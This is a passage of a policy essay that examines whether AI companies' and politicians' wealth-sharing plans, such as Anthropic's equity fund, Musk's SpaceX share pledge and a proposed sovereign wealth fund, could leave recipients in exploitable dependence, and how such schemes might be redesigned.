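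Some critics have also confused the fund with Anthropic's other pledges. David Sacks, a former technology adviser to President Trump, wrote that the company had put 20 per cent of its equity in an LLC, but only the 5 per cent goes there. The rest comes from the founders, who have promised to give away 80 per cent of their holdings, and from employees who donate shares to charities they choose. Anthropic matches the employees' donations at up to three to one. TechCrunch estimated that the employees' gifts might be worth $23 billion and the matching shares $53 billion. It expected much of this to go to AI safety research and to groups associated with effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. A woman who has lost her wages can't count on these gifts for income, because she would receive money only if a charity picked her.

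### A share for every child

Musk responded to Anthropic's announcement by recommending that it give shares "directly to the public". This advice is relevant to the condition of discretion because once a child owns a share outright, Musk can't withhold it or attach terms to it, even if the family annoys him.

Musk still decides everything about the SpaceX share he has promised every child in America. He has not said which children would qualify, how the shares would reach them or exactly when, according to IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk Pledges a SpaceX Share to Every Kid in America*, and he didn't answer people who asked whether the offer was only for citizens. The Western Journal's *Elon Musk Announces Plan to Distribute a Financial Gift* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that the terms of SpaceX's listing bar him from selling or trading most of his stock until June 2027. He made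 the promise in a social media post, and it is hard to see how a parent could enforce it if nothing arrived. He also called the gift "the first of many". He could withhold any later shares too, so a family that had come to expect one every year would have some reason to stay on good terms with him.

The gift could go through the Trump Accounts, which Congress created in 2025 as investment accounts for children. The Los Angeles Times' *Michael and Susan Dell pledge a historic $6.25 billion* (2025) sets out the rules. Any American child under 18 with a Social Security number can have an account. The money must go into a fund that tracks the whole stock market, and at 18 the owner can withdraw it for education, a home or a business. The Treasury deposits $1,000 for each child born from 2025 to 2028.

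Donors to these accounts can choose recipients by area but don't have to judge individual families. Michael and Susan Dell pledged $250 each to 25 million children aged ten or under in postal districts where the median family income is $150,000 or less. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, promised one share each to more than two million older children, mainly in poorer areas. This limits a donor's power to threaten, since punishing one family would mean leaving out its whole district. Lawmakers could also choose the timing. The accounts opened four months before the 2026 midterm elections, and the Treasury's deposits will end just after the 2028 presidential election.

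If Musk used the accounts and the rule about index funds applied to his gift, each child would own a share of the whole market rather than SpaceX in particular. That might be better for the child, because SpaceX's shares fell from around $225 soon after its June listing to $146 in mid-October.

The public might also pay for much of the gift without having any say in who benefits. Ray Madoff, a law professor at Boston College, told Marketplace that Musk could save about $7 billion in tax by giving roughly $10 billion of stock through a charitable vehicle. The Treasury would then bear most of the cost. Any donor who gets a tax deduction, including the Dells and Anthropic's employees, leaves the public paying for part of a gift it doesn't control.

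### Plans that would make the state the payer

Sanders proposed his fund on 1 June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). The national sovereign wealth fund would hold a 50% stake in the large AI companies. A law would take the shares, so the companies could not back out of contributing, but Congress would have discretion. People could sue for whatever the law granted them, but a later Congress could reduce it, as Alaska's politicians have reduced that state's dividend.

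Public ownership on this scale would also change what the government wanted from the companies. If a regulator delayed a dangerous model for a year, the companies' profits might fall, and so would the payments to voters. Politicians would then have a reason to allow the model's release. But if the public's shares carried votes, the government could replace a company's directors, which would give it more control over the company than a tax authority has.

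OpenAI's idea of a public wealth fund seems likely to leave similar decisions to legislators. But if contributions were voluntary, OpenAI and its rivals would keep their discretion over the size of the fund, even if a statute fixed everyone's share. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reports that the companies have not settled how their proposals would work, how transparent they would be or who would choose the beneficiaries.

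The administration has talked of an AI dividend but has given even less detail to assess. If Congress wrote such a dividend into law, a claimant could sue an official who withheld it, but a president who paid it on his own decision could presumably stop it the same way.

### What the funds would pay

The next table is a calculation, not a forecast. It assumes that each fund pays out 4 per cent of its value a year, split equally among 342 million US residents.

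| Fund | Value | Yearly payout | Each resident's yearly payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fund of $50 billion | $50 billion | $2 billion | $6 |
| Anthropic's fund at about $95 a share | $80 billion | $3.2 billion | $9 |
| Anthropic's fund at $124.50 a share, after one addition by the board | $148 billion | $5.9 billion | $17 |
| Half of Anthropic, SpaceX and OpenAI | $2.2 trillion | $90 billion | $260 |
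| A fund of $7 trillion | $7 trillion | $280 billion | $820 |
| A fund that could pay everyone $12,000 | $103 trillion | $4.1 trillion | $12,000 |

The third row uses the share price at which the fund could next grow, according to UA.News. The fourth row uses Anthropic's value of $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, a value of about $1.9 trillion for SpaceX based on its share price on 19 October, and the $1.25 trillion valuation that OpenAI was reportedly seeking from investors (The Paypers, *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, 2026). A fund that owned half of each company would need companies worth $14 trillion to reach $7 trillion, so it would have to include several of the older technology giants.

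Before the listing, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's 'Public Good' Share Pledge* (2026) valued Anthropic's 5 per cent at between $75 billion and $100 billion. On 19 November the shares moved across most of that range, reaching $115 and closing at about $97. The difference was worth some $15 billion to the fund, more than Musk's whole gift would cost at October prices.

The single share Musk would give each child was worth about $146. At a return of 4 per cent, it would earn the child about $6 a year, although the child might have to sell part of the share to get the money. Musk holds some 6.42 billion shares, so giving one to each of the country's 73 million children would take about 1 per cent of them. If he gave them all away, each child would have 88 shares, worth about $12,800, which would earn a little over $500 a year at the same rate.

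None of these sums creates acute need if it is paid equally to everyone. In the earlier calculation of what a household would put up with to keep its income, the most a person with $25,000 of her own would accept to keep $820 a year is a burden as bad as losing 3 per cent of her income. She would accept almost no burden to keep $9. On these figures, each plan passes Goodin's test today, however much discretion the payer has.

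### The same money for fewer people

But Anthropic has not promised to pay everyone equally, and payments to "specific populations" could be much larger. With $3.2 billion a year, the fund could pay $20,000 each to 160,000 people who had lost their jobs to AI. If each of them had another $10,000 a year from odd jobs and relatives, they would accept a burden as bad as losing two thirds of their income to keep the payment. They would have no comparable source of money, the LLC would be free to drop any of them, and it would lose nothing if they refused its terms. All four conditions would therefore hold even if the fund stayed at its present size.

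An assessor who divided the fund by the national population would miss this. If several hundred of these people lived in one town, they might not sign a petition against a data centre that the company wanted to build there, even if it had asked nothing of them. The rule against political donations restricts the fund's spending but doesn't protect recipients who are afraid to vote or speak against their payer. There is no sign that Anthropic intends to use payments in this way. The same risk would arise if Musk paid 160,000 people in Texas enough to live on, or if OpenAI did so in California.

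### The verdicts

The table below gives the verdict on each plan. The need column describes the plans at their present scale, while the columns to its right assume that people have lost their wages and live mainly on the plan.

| Plan | Need at present scale | Discretion | Sole source | Asymmetry of power | Exploitable if people lived on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fund | Slight if it pays everyone, acute if it gives a few people a living | The company's, almost complete | Yes | Strong | Yes |
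| Musk's shares before delivery | Slight | Musk's, complete | Yes | Strong | Yes |
| Musk's shares after delivery | Slight | None over the share itself | No, if owners can sell and buy other assets | Weak | No, but they could still lose their money |
| Trump Accounts | Slight | Congress and donors choose who gets deposits, and Congress sets the rules for using them | Yes for future deposits | Strong for future deposits | Only through future deposits or a change in the law |
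| Sanders's fund | Slight | Congress's, over the rules | Yes | Strong, unless voters can remove those who cut payments | Yes, if Congress could cut off groups it disliked |
| OpenAI's proposed fund | No amount set | Probably the legislature's, and also the companies' if they contribute voluntarily | Yes | As for Sanders's fund | Depends on the terms |
| The administration's AI dividend | No amount set | Undecided | Yes | As for Sanders's fund | Depends on the terms |

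The plans differ most in who has discretion. Musk's plan would do best if he delivered the shares, but they would protect people only as far as their value allowed. A child with $146 of stock would not depend on Musk, but if her parents lost their wages, she would still depend on someone else for food.

Sanders's fund and Anthropic's fund get similar entries for different reasons. To change the payments from Sanders's fund, Congress would have to vote in public and apply its rules to whole classes of people, and recipients could vote against its members. Anthropic could change its fund's payments at a board meeting, where someone who had lost her job to AI would have no vote.

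### If the payments grew and wages fell

A $7 trillion fund would pay a family of four $3,280 a year. If the family earned $25,000, they would accept a burden up to as bad as losing 12 per cent of their total income to keep the payment. If their earnings fell to $5,000, they would accept one up to as bad as losing 40 per cent. An assessor who had approved the plan when it began would then have to reassess it, even though its terms had not changed.

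Anthropic's fund could also grow faster than its present size suggests, because the board can give it a larger proportion of the company as the share price rises. The formula that Sultan and Shah report allows an increase with each 50 per cent step in the price, which can be read in two ways. Suppose the price rose tenfold from the $83 at which Anthropic first sold its shares. If each step is 50 per cent of the original price, there would be 18 steps and the fund could hold 41 per cent of the company. On the table's assumptions, and ignoring dilution from new shares, it could then pay each resident about $680 a year. If each step is 50 per cent above the last, there would be only five steps, and the fund could hold 15 per cent and pay about $250.

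Even after a tenfold rise, the fund could not support the whole country, but with 41 per cent it could pay $20,000 a year to more than 11 million people. The board would decide whether to take each of those steps, so it could stop the growth at any point, including after many people had begun to rely on the fund.

People will find it easier to insist on enforceable terms from any of these givers now, before they depend on the payments. Someone who gets $9 a year risks only that amount if she criticises the fund's managers in a newspaper. Once she lives on the payment, she will have to ask for her rights from people who can cut off her income.

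### Gifts and control

Jean-Christophe Bélisle-Pipon makes the most general case against this kind of support in *AI, universal basic income, and power* (2025). He discusses technology leaders, including Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, who present a universal basic income as the answer to job losses from AI. He applies the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of symbolic violence, which is domination that the people under it come to accept as natural. He argues that the promise of a payment makes the concentration of wealth look acceptable, pacifies the people who lose from it and leaves them dependent on the system that excluded them.

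Goodin's test supports part of this argument. A company that controls both the technology that removes people's wages and the payment that replaces those wages would have great power over people. But Bélisle-Pipon's objection covers more than exploitable dependence. It could also apply to a payment that nobody could withhold, if the payment persuaded people to accept a distribution of power they would otherwise have resisted. Goodin's conditions can't settle that complaint. They also don't support treating every payment from a company as a means of control, since $9 a year from an AI fund doesn't give anyone control over a person with a good wage.

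Defenders of voluntary sharing can say that no law required Anthropic or Musk to give anything, and that a small gift leaves people better off than none. Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed Anthropic's commitment at a time when, he said, some billionaires were "diminishing the importance of philanthropy". He told Boston 25 News that he was hopeful but wouldn't get too excited until he saw evidence of what was happening, and he warned the company against the "arrogance" of earlier technology barons who thought that success in business had taught them how to give. Others in the same report were harsher, including Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and longtime critic of AI companies, who said that "Anthropic is playing games here".

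The defenders are right about the gifts considered in isolation, but whether the public gains overall depends on what would have happened without them. If the prospect of $9 a year from a company persuaded voters to give up a fund that would have paid them $260, they would be worse off. Companies may also give because they fear such a law. Sanders made his proposal more than four months before Anthropic and Musk made theirs, and their announcements came while the public was growing more worried about AI. Neither effect is easy to demonstrate from the timing alone.

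Nobody can take back shares that people own outright, but such shares raise a different worry about influence. A family with 88 SpaceX shares for each of its children would have nothing to fear from Musk's displeasure. Its members might still consider the effect on their shares, worth about $12,800 per child, when they voted on how to tax or regulate SpaceX.

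## Designing provision so that a condition fails

Shares that a family owns outright remove the giver's power over the family, and other designs can do the same. Under Goodin's test, a designer has to remove only one of the four conditions. But any safeguard can fail, so it is wise to weaken several conditions, though each safeguard has drawbacks and usually gives power to someone new.

### Reserves against need

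A household with a year's expenses in the bank can refuse a demand and wait for a court ruling or an election. A scheme could create such reserves by paying people some of their money in advance. Suppose it pays £1,000 a month and an appeal against a stopped payment takes eight months. Each recipient needs £8,000 to cover that period, so reserves for 50 million adults would cost £400 billion. The scheme could instead hold back £100 from each monthly payment, but the reserves would then take nearly seven years to build up.

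If people can withdraw the reserve freely, many will spend it on other emergencies and have nothing left when the provider threatens them. If they need permission, whoever grants it gains discretion. A bank that releases the money automatically whenever a payment is ten days late would be safer, but a government that can freeze bank accounts could still stop the reserve along with the payment.

A reserve supports someone only for a limited time. To replace £12,000 a year permanently at a return of 4 per cent, someone would need £300,000 of investments, and 50 million adults would need £15 trillion between them. Trammell and Ho ask why a state should hand out capital when it could pay cash and let people buy their own. One reason is that people used to living by their labour might save too little or invest badly, and another is that a large fund can invest more cheaply than millions of small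 savers. They also suggest that widespread ownership protects an owner's neighbours by making it harder for the very rich to gain undue influence. This last reason matters most for exploitability, because if only one household in ten could hold out against a provider, the other nine would be little safer than before.

Cash payments also need protection from lenders. A woman who has pledged the next ten years of her basic income to repay a loan is destitute even if the state pays on time. Trammell and Ho mention that a government might forbid such borrowing, as the United States does for Social Security.

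### Rules against discretion

Payment by formula stops an official from paying one resident less than another, provided the formula uses facts anyone can check. But it removes the flexibility Titmuss wanted for unusual cases. The payment can also gradually become inadequate even if everyone follows the formula. Growiec and colleagues point out that a fixed basic income would soon become irrelevant in a fast-growing economy, so the formula has to tie the payment to something that grows, such as income from capital. They expect capital owners to lobby for slower growth in the payment. If output grew by 10 per cent a year and the payment by 5 per cent, the payment's share of output would fall by about 60 per cent in twenty years. Recipients could buy more machine-made goods than before but would fall far behind in competing for housing.

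The choice of tax matters for the same reason. Growiec and colleagues predict that if AI could do every essential task, a growing share of income would go to the owners of scarce hardware, and the share earned by AI software would fall towards zero. A dividend funded by a tax on the use of AI models might therefore shrink even while the economy boomed.

A legislature can change an ordinary formula by a simple vote. Constitutional entrenchment makes this harder, but only for the parts of the scheme it covers. Alaska's constitution protects the principal of the state's fund but not the dividend. Entrenchment also makes mistakes harder to correct. If any change needs a two-thirds majority, just over a third of legislators can block an increase that the rest think necessary. And a government that can't change the formula may still be able to narrow the definition of a resident.

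Independent trustees take decisions away from politicians, but they don't have to make all those decisions themselves. The people who invest a fund don't have to choose who receives its income, and the safest trustees have no power to vary a payment. Even these trustees can lose the money, and a government that can't dismiss them may wait for their terms to end and appoint its friends.

A claim enforceable in court lets the recipient challenge all these people. For it to be useful to someone with little money, payments should continue until the court decides, and an association should be able to sue on behalf of thousands of claimants together. The drawback is that some people will receive money they were not entitled to, and the state will rarely get it back.

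### Norway's restraint

Norway relies on much weaker rules than these. By law, all the state's net cash flow from petroleum goes into the Government Pension Fund Global, and only parliament can decide to move money from the fund to the budget, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Norwegian Fiscal Policy Framework*. Since 2001 a spending rule has "guided" these withdrawals, which should over time match the fund's expected return after inflation. The money pays for public services, so no resident can claim a share.

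In 2017 Norway's government followed a commission's advice and lowered the fund's expected return from 4 to 3 per cent, according to NHH's *When Norway rewrote the fiscal rule*. This reduced the guideline for annual withdrawals from 40 kroner to 30 for every 1,000 kroner in the fund. The finance minister who proposed the cut belonged to the Progress Party, which had argued for larger withdrawals for years. NewsInEnglish.no noted the irony and wrote that Norway's political leaders had generally restrained themselves.

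Spending has not always stayed below the guideline. The Norwegian government used 3.6 per cent of the fund in 2021, during an economic crisis, then budgeted for 2.6 per cent in 2022, according to the pensions publication IPE. In its budget paper for 2024, the government accepted that spending might exceed the guideline if the fund lost a lot of value. Official advisers have since recommended looking into a different kind of rule. The finance minister at the time, Trygve Slagsvold Vedum, replied that the existing rule was a cornerstone of Norwegian politics with broad support, IPE reports.

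A parliamentary majority could ignore the rule at the next budget, so the rule is effective only because it has broad support. Alaska's politicians had similar legal freedom and used it to cut the dividend. Copying Norway's statute would not give another country Norway's political habits.

Those habits might not survive in Norway either if most voters lived directly on the withdrawals. Their votes would protect them against cuts, but they would also have a strong reason to vote for larger withdrawals. A fund that earns 3 per cent a year and pays out 6 per cent loses half its value in about 23 years.

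### More than one source

Having several payers protects people only if the payers get their money from different sources and nobody controls them all. Even then, each payer may use the others as an excuse to pay less. If a state fund and a city each pay a man £500 a month, the city may decide that he no longer needs its half. A law could forbid each payer from counting the other's payments when it sets its own.

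Universal basic capital goes further by putting assets in each person's name. Growiec and colleagues note that the income then rises with the value of capital, so it doesn't depend on a separate index that owners could lobby against. They cite Garman's proposal to make large companies transfer part of their stock to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everyone. Because companies might respond by moving abroad, Garman would base each company's contribution on its sales in the country. A company that moved would still have to contribute as long as it sold there.

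People who depend on AI services, such as tutoring or medical advice, could also run some of them themselves. Suppose 5,000 households each put £200 into a cooperative, which spends the £1 million on computers and runs an open-weight model. No supplier could take the model back, but the cooperative would need electricity, spare parts and people who understood the machines. Vrousalis warns that those who control technical knowledge can exploit those who lack it, even when capital is equally owned. If the cooperative had only one technician, its members would then depend on that person as their only source of this knowledge.

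### What happened to Russia's vouchers

Russia tried to spread ownership across its population in the 1990s. About 144 million people received vouchers with a face value equivalent to roughly $25, according to The Irish Times' *Why privatisation is still a dirty word to Russians*. They had until July 1994 to exchange the vouchers for a stake in their own employer, bid for shares at public auctions or put them into investment funds. Prices were soaring, and millions sold their vouchers for quick cash at street kiosks.

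In the programme's last month, The Moscow Times' *Jury Is Out On Voucher Privatization* reported a poll on what people had done with them:

| What people did with their vouchers | Share of Russians |
|---|---|
| Invested them | 46% |
| Sold them for cash | 30% |
| Gave them away | 12% |
| Nothing yet | 12% |

Some investors lost everything when unlicensed funds collapsed and the directors disappeared with the money. The Moscow Times' *Vouchers Reflect Schism Over Privatization* still considered it premature to call the programme a failure, since investments take time to pay off. It reported that more than 40 million Russians held shares in companies or funds by the end, a larger number than in the United States.

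But holding shares gave people little control. Frydman, Pistor and Rapaczynski, in *Investing in Insider-Dominated Firms*, surveyed 148 of the funds, which together owned shares in about 5,000 companies. The funds tried to influence these companies, for example by getting seats on their boards, but insiders, especially managers, dominated most of them. Kraakman, Black and Tarassova had supported rapid mass privatisation, but in *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* (2000) they came to think that it leads to massive self-dealing in a country without good means of controlling such abuse. A manager might, for instance, sell his factory's output cheaply to a trading company he owns, so that the shareholders keep their shares but receive nothing.

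The vouchers show how widely distributed assets can become concentrated, but they were too small to live on, so they don't show how people behave when they depend on such assets. Ownership concentrates faster when people need to sell. If one in twenty remaining holders had to sell each year and never bought back, only 36 per cent of the original holders would still have their shares after twenty years. Growiec and colleagues conclude that people should not be able to transfer or accumulate their basic capital. This would stop people from buying up other people's capital, but a family facing eviction couldn't use its own to pay the rent, so it would need a separate reserve.

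A ban on sales would not constrain the managers. World Bank evaluators thought more countries might have followed Estonia, which in some cases let people use vouchers only to buy minority stakes in firms where a core investor had already bought control. Such an investor has a reason to look after the firm. But voucher holders would still depend on the investor's willingness to share the profits, unless the law required the same dividend on every share.

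Managers can also shape a scheme before it begins. In *Voucher Privatization*, Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1994) found that politics largely determined the design of the mass privatisation programmes in eastern Europe. Founders and investors would probably bargain in a similar way over an AI share scheme that would dilute their holdings.

### Control over the machines

Votes, shareholder rights and the power to halt production all reduce the asymmetry of power, because they let people penalize the provider. Trammell and Ho rank the main schemes by how much control over capital each gives to individuals. The table adds a last column showing who could still cut off the income.

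| Scheme, from least control to most | What people control | Who could still cut off their income |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Nothing | The donors |
| Universal basic income | Their votes for the politicians who tax and regulate companies | The legislature |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The same votes, and shares that the state holds and votes for them | The legislature or the fund's managers |
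| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own, with dividends and perhaps votes | Company managers and large shareholders |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Shares, and devices that can direct, stop or destroy some machines | Anyone who could disable or outlast the devices |

A sovereign wealth fund ranks above a basic income partly because shareholders receive dividends wherever a company moves, whereas a government may be unable to tax a company that moves abroad. Trammell and Ho concede that control has more than one dimension. A state fund that votes a large block of shares might influence a company more than millions of people who each own a few and seldom vote. Shareholders' votes also give them little control if the founders hold special shares that outvote everyone else, as Anthropic's founders do on ordinary matters.

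The ranking measures control over capital, not protection against exploitation. If a constitution fixed the amount of a basic income and courts enforced it, the payer might have less discretion than a company that decides each year whether to pay a dividend.

Kill switches are meant to give owners the kind of leverage that strikes give workers. If robots did all the work, people could no longer stop production by refusing to work, but they could switch off robots they owned. Unlike a court order, this wouldn't require anyone else's cooperation. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea may sound cartoonish, and use it to illustrate an extreme case of direct control. They warn of immense risks if governments built means of destruction into critical infrastructure and did it badly.

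One of these risks grows with the number of switches. Suppose 1,000 people each have a switch that could destroy a power station, and each switch has a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of falling into the wrong hands or going off by mistake. The chance that somebody destroys the station that year is almost one in ten. Requiring several hundred owners to act together would make accidents very unlikely, but it would give power to whoever could organise the owners.

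A switch can also make other people depend on its owner. A man who could shut down a town's waterworks would control something the townspeople needed and could get nowhere else, and he could hurt them far more than they could hurt him. All of Goodin's conditions would then hold. The company might also offer poor owners cash for their switches, as Russian buyers did for vouchers.

A power to pause some machines for a few weeks would be safer than a power to destroy them, especially if it excluded hospitals, water and electricity. It would also be weaker, because a company that expected pauses could build spare data centres and wait, as employers have sometimes stockpiled goods before a strike.

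### Pettit and Vrousalis on basic income

Switches would hardly be necessary if a guaranteed income were enough to free people from those with power over them. Breen (2017), in *Non-Domination, Workplace Republicanism, and the Justification of Worker Voice and Control*, attributes a view of this kind to the republican theorists Pettit and Lovett. On this view, existing regulations, a free market and an effective right to leave are enough to counter domination by employers, if an unconditional basic income makes leaving affordable.

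*Would a Universal Basic Income Advance Republican Liberty?* (2025) sets out the wider republican case for a basic income. No official has to judge whether a claimant has really looked for work, and someone thinking of leaving a job or a marriage knows that the money will keep coming. Because the payment goes to individuals, spouses depend less on each other. Ideally, Lovett would have the constitution protect the payment from changing political majorities.

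The same article argues that a basic income would probably not make workers feel free to leave, because people consider how much worse off they would be as well as whether they would be poor. Unemployment insurance often replaces more of a worker's income than a basic income could. In 2022, a single person in Denmark who had earned about two thirds of the average wage could keep 78 per cent of their income after losing a job, compared with an OECD average of 65 per cent.

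Insurance, however, requires an official to approve the claim. The earlier calculation of the heaviest burden a household will bear can be used to compare insurance with a basic income. Suppose a worker has £30,000 a year after tax. With a basic income of £12,000 to fall back on, the heaviest burden she would accept from her employer would be as bad as losing 60 per cent of her income. With insurance certain to pay £19,500, the figure would be 35 per cent. If a refused claim would leave her with £3,000, insurance protects her better than the basic income only while the chance of refusal is below about 26 per cent. A basic income paid alongside insurance would protect her better than either alone.

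Other republicans, whom Breen calls workplace republicans, think a right to leave is not enough and want workers to have a say in how managers run the firm. For example, a nurse with a tyrannical manager could quit and live on a basic income, but she would have to give up a hospital she loves to escape him.

Vrousalis argues, on different grounds, that a basic income will not normally be enough to end exploitation. He adapts his example of two landowners, one with a much more productive plot. The richer man works for two hours and gives the product to the poorer man, who can live decently on it. In return, the poorer man works for twelve hours on the richer man's land and ends up with only slightly more than he was given. With invented numbers, if the two hours produce 10 units of food and the twelve hours 40, the poorer man might end up with 11 units and the richer man with 39. Vrousalis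 thinks a person on a basic income who works for a capitalist is in the poorer man's position.

Pettit and Vrousalis disagree partly because they worry about different things. As long as the poorer man gets his 10 units whether or not he works, he can leave a bullying employer, as Pettit wants, but he can't get a fairer share. Vrousalis has the better argument about unequal gains, and Pettit about the employer's power to command.

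Neither argument shows that a basic income protects the worker from whoever pays it. In Vrousalis's example, the richer man produces the income himself. If he could also withhold it, he could demand much more than twelve hours of work. An AI company that voluntarily funded a national dividend would have the same power. In a fully automated economy, it might have no use for people's labour. In that case it couldn't exploit them economically in Vrousalis's sense, which requires taking their labour or its fruits. But it could still use their dependence to get votes, personal data or silence, and that would count as exploitation under his general definition.

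### Making the provider obey

Entrenched rules and legal rights protect people only while someone enforces them. If a minister ignored a court order to restore a dividend, the judges would need treasury staff to release the money or police to act against those who refused.

A design can help by making the provider act to stop provision. A government that pays from its own account each month can stop by doing nothing. If it has already given next year's money to an independent bank, with instructions to pay on the first of every month, it has to persuade or force the bank's staff to break the law to stop the payments. Household reserves and personal shares have the same advantage, because the provider must take them away.

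Dividing control of the payment system makes such pressure harder to apply. Suppose three institutions each hold the list of recipients, and each has a 5 per cent chance of coming under the control of a thief or a hostile government in a given year. If any one of them could release the money, there would be a 14 per cent chance that somebody could steal it. If any two had to agree, that chance would fall to 0.7 per cent. The chance that somebody could block an honest payment would also be 0.7 per cent, because that would require control of two institutions. These figures assume that the three fail independently, so they should not all use the same software or answer to the same minister.

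A claim is harder to enforce against a company that can leave the country. Growiec and colleagues discuss a proposal by Larsen and colleagues to sell permits for building computing power and robots, and to distribute the proceeds as a "Citizen's Dividend". The state collects the money before the machines are built, so it doesn't have to collect it from profits later, though somebody must inspect the sites. Owning shares in a foreign company avoids the need to tax it, but leaves the owner exposed to the foreign government, which could freeze the shares, as Western countries froze a large part of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022.

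Every arrangement of this kind eventually depends on people whom nobody can compel, because any authority added to control the police would itself need to be controlled. A rule holds when each powerful person expects the others to resist if he breaks it, as with the rich taxpayers Trammell and Ho describe. Norwegian parties keep to the spending rule for much the same reason.

A designer can make such resistance more likely by making violations obvious. If everyone receives the same amount on the same day, the whole country will know by evening if the government has stopped paying. It also helps if judges, soldiers and police live partly on the same dividend. A government that planned to stop the dividend would probably start by paying these groups separately, and that change would warn everyone else.

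### Redesigning an AI dividend

Consider an invented country of 10 million adults where an AI company voluntarily pays everyone £1,000 a month, at a cost of £120 billion a year. People have another £3,000 a year from odd jobs and relatives. The company can drop anyone it likes, so a person with nothing else to fall back on would accept a burden as bad as losing 80 per cent of her income to keep the payment. The country could change the scheme in this order:

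| Change | Condition it weakens | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A law taxes the company and pays every adult resident by formula | The company's discretion | The legislature, which sets the tax and the formula |
| 2. Trustees hold a year's money in advance, and payments continue during any court case | Discretion over individual cases and over the payment system | Trustees and judges |
| 3. The constitution protects the tax and the formula, which only a two-thirds vote can change | The legislature's discretion over the rules | Just over a third of the legislators, and the courts that interpret the text |
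| 4. Everyone gets an £8,000 reserve, which a bank releases if a payment is ten days late | Need | The bank |
| 5. A quarter of the tax buys shares for personal accounts that people cannot sell or pledge | Sole source, and need | The managers who invest and vote the shares |
| 6. Residents elect half the trustees, and an elected council can pause some of the company's computers if it withholds the tax | Asymmetry of power | The council, and whoever can organise voters |

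The first three changes make it difficult to punish an individual. If they leave her with a one-in-ten chance of losing the payment when she refuses a demand, the heaviest burden she would accept falls from 80 to 15 per cent of her income. They protect a group less if a large majority dislikes it, because two thirds of the legislators could still vote to exclude it.

The reserves would cost £80 billion, or eight months' revenue from the tax. They come before the personal accounts because the accounts take much longer to build. If the accounts held shares in many industries and countries and earned 4 per cent a year, a quarter of the tax would take about 22 years to give everyone £100,000. Until then the monthly payment would be £750 instead of £1,000, so today's recipients would pay for much of the security that later ones enjoy.

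Once full, each account would pay £4,000 a year, so the dividend could fall to £8,000 without reducing anyone's income below the original £15,000. If the dividend then stopped, a recipient would still have £7,000 a year, and her reserve would replace the missing £8,000 for twelve months. After that, she would have lost 53 per cent of her income, which is serious but much better than losing 80 per cent.

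The accounts would also put £1 trillion of shares under somebody's management. The managers could use the votes to influence thousands of companies, including the AI company's competitors. The law could give each resident the votes attached to her own shares, but few people would study the resolutions of companies they had never heard of. Most would accept a default, so whoever set it would control most of the votes.

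The council's power to pause the company's computers is useful only if it covers a large share of them. Suppose the company earns £300 billion a year before tax, in proportion to the computing power it runs. Pausing a fifth of the computers for a year would cost it £60 billion, but refusing to pay the tax would save it £120 billion. To make refusal unprofitable, the council would have to be able to pause more than two fifths. That would interrupt services that residents rely on, and the council would have to choose which clinics, schools and businesses to spare.
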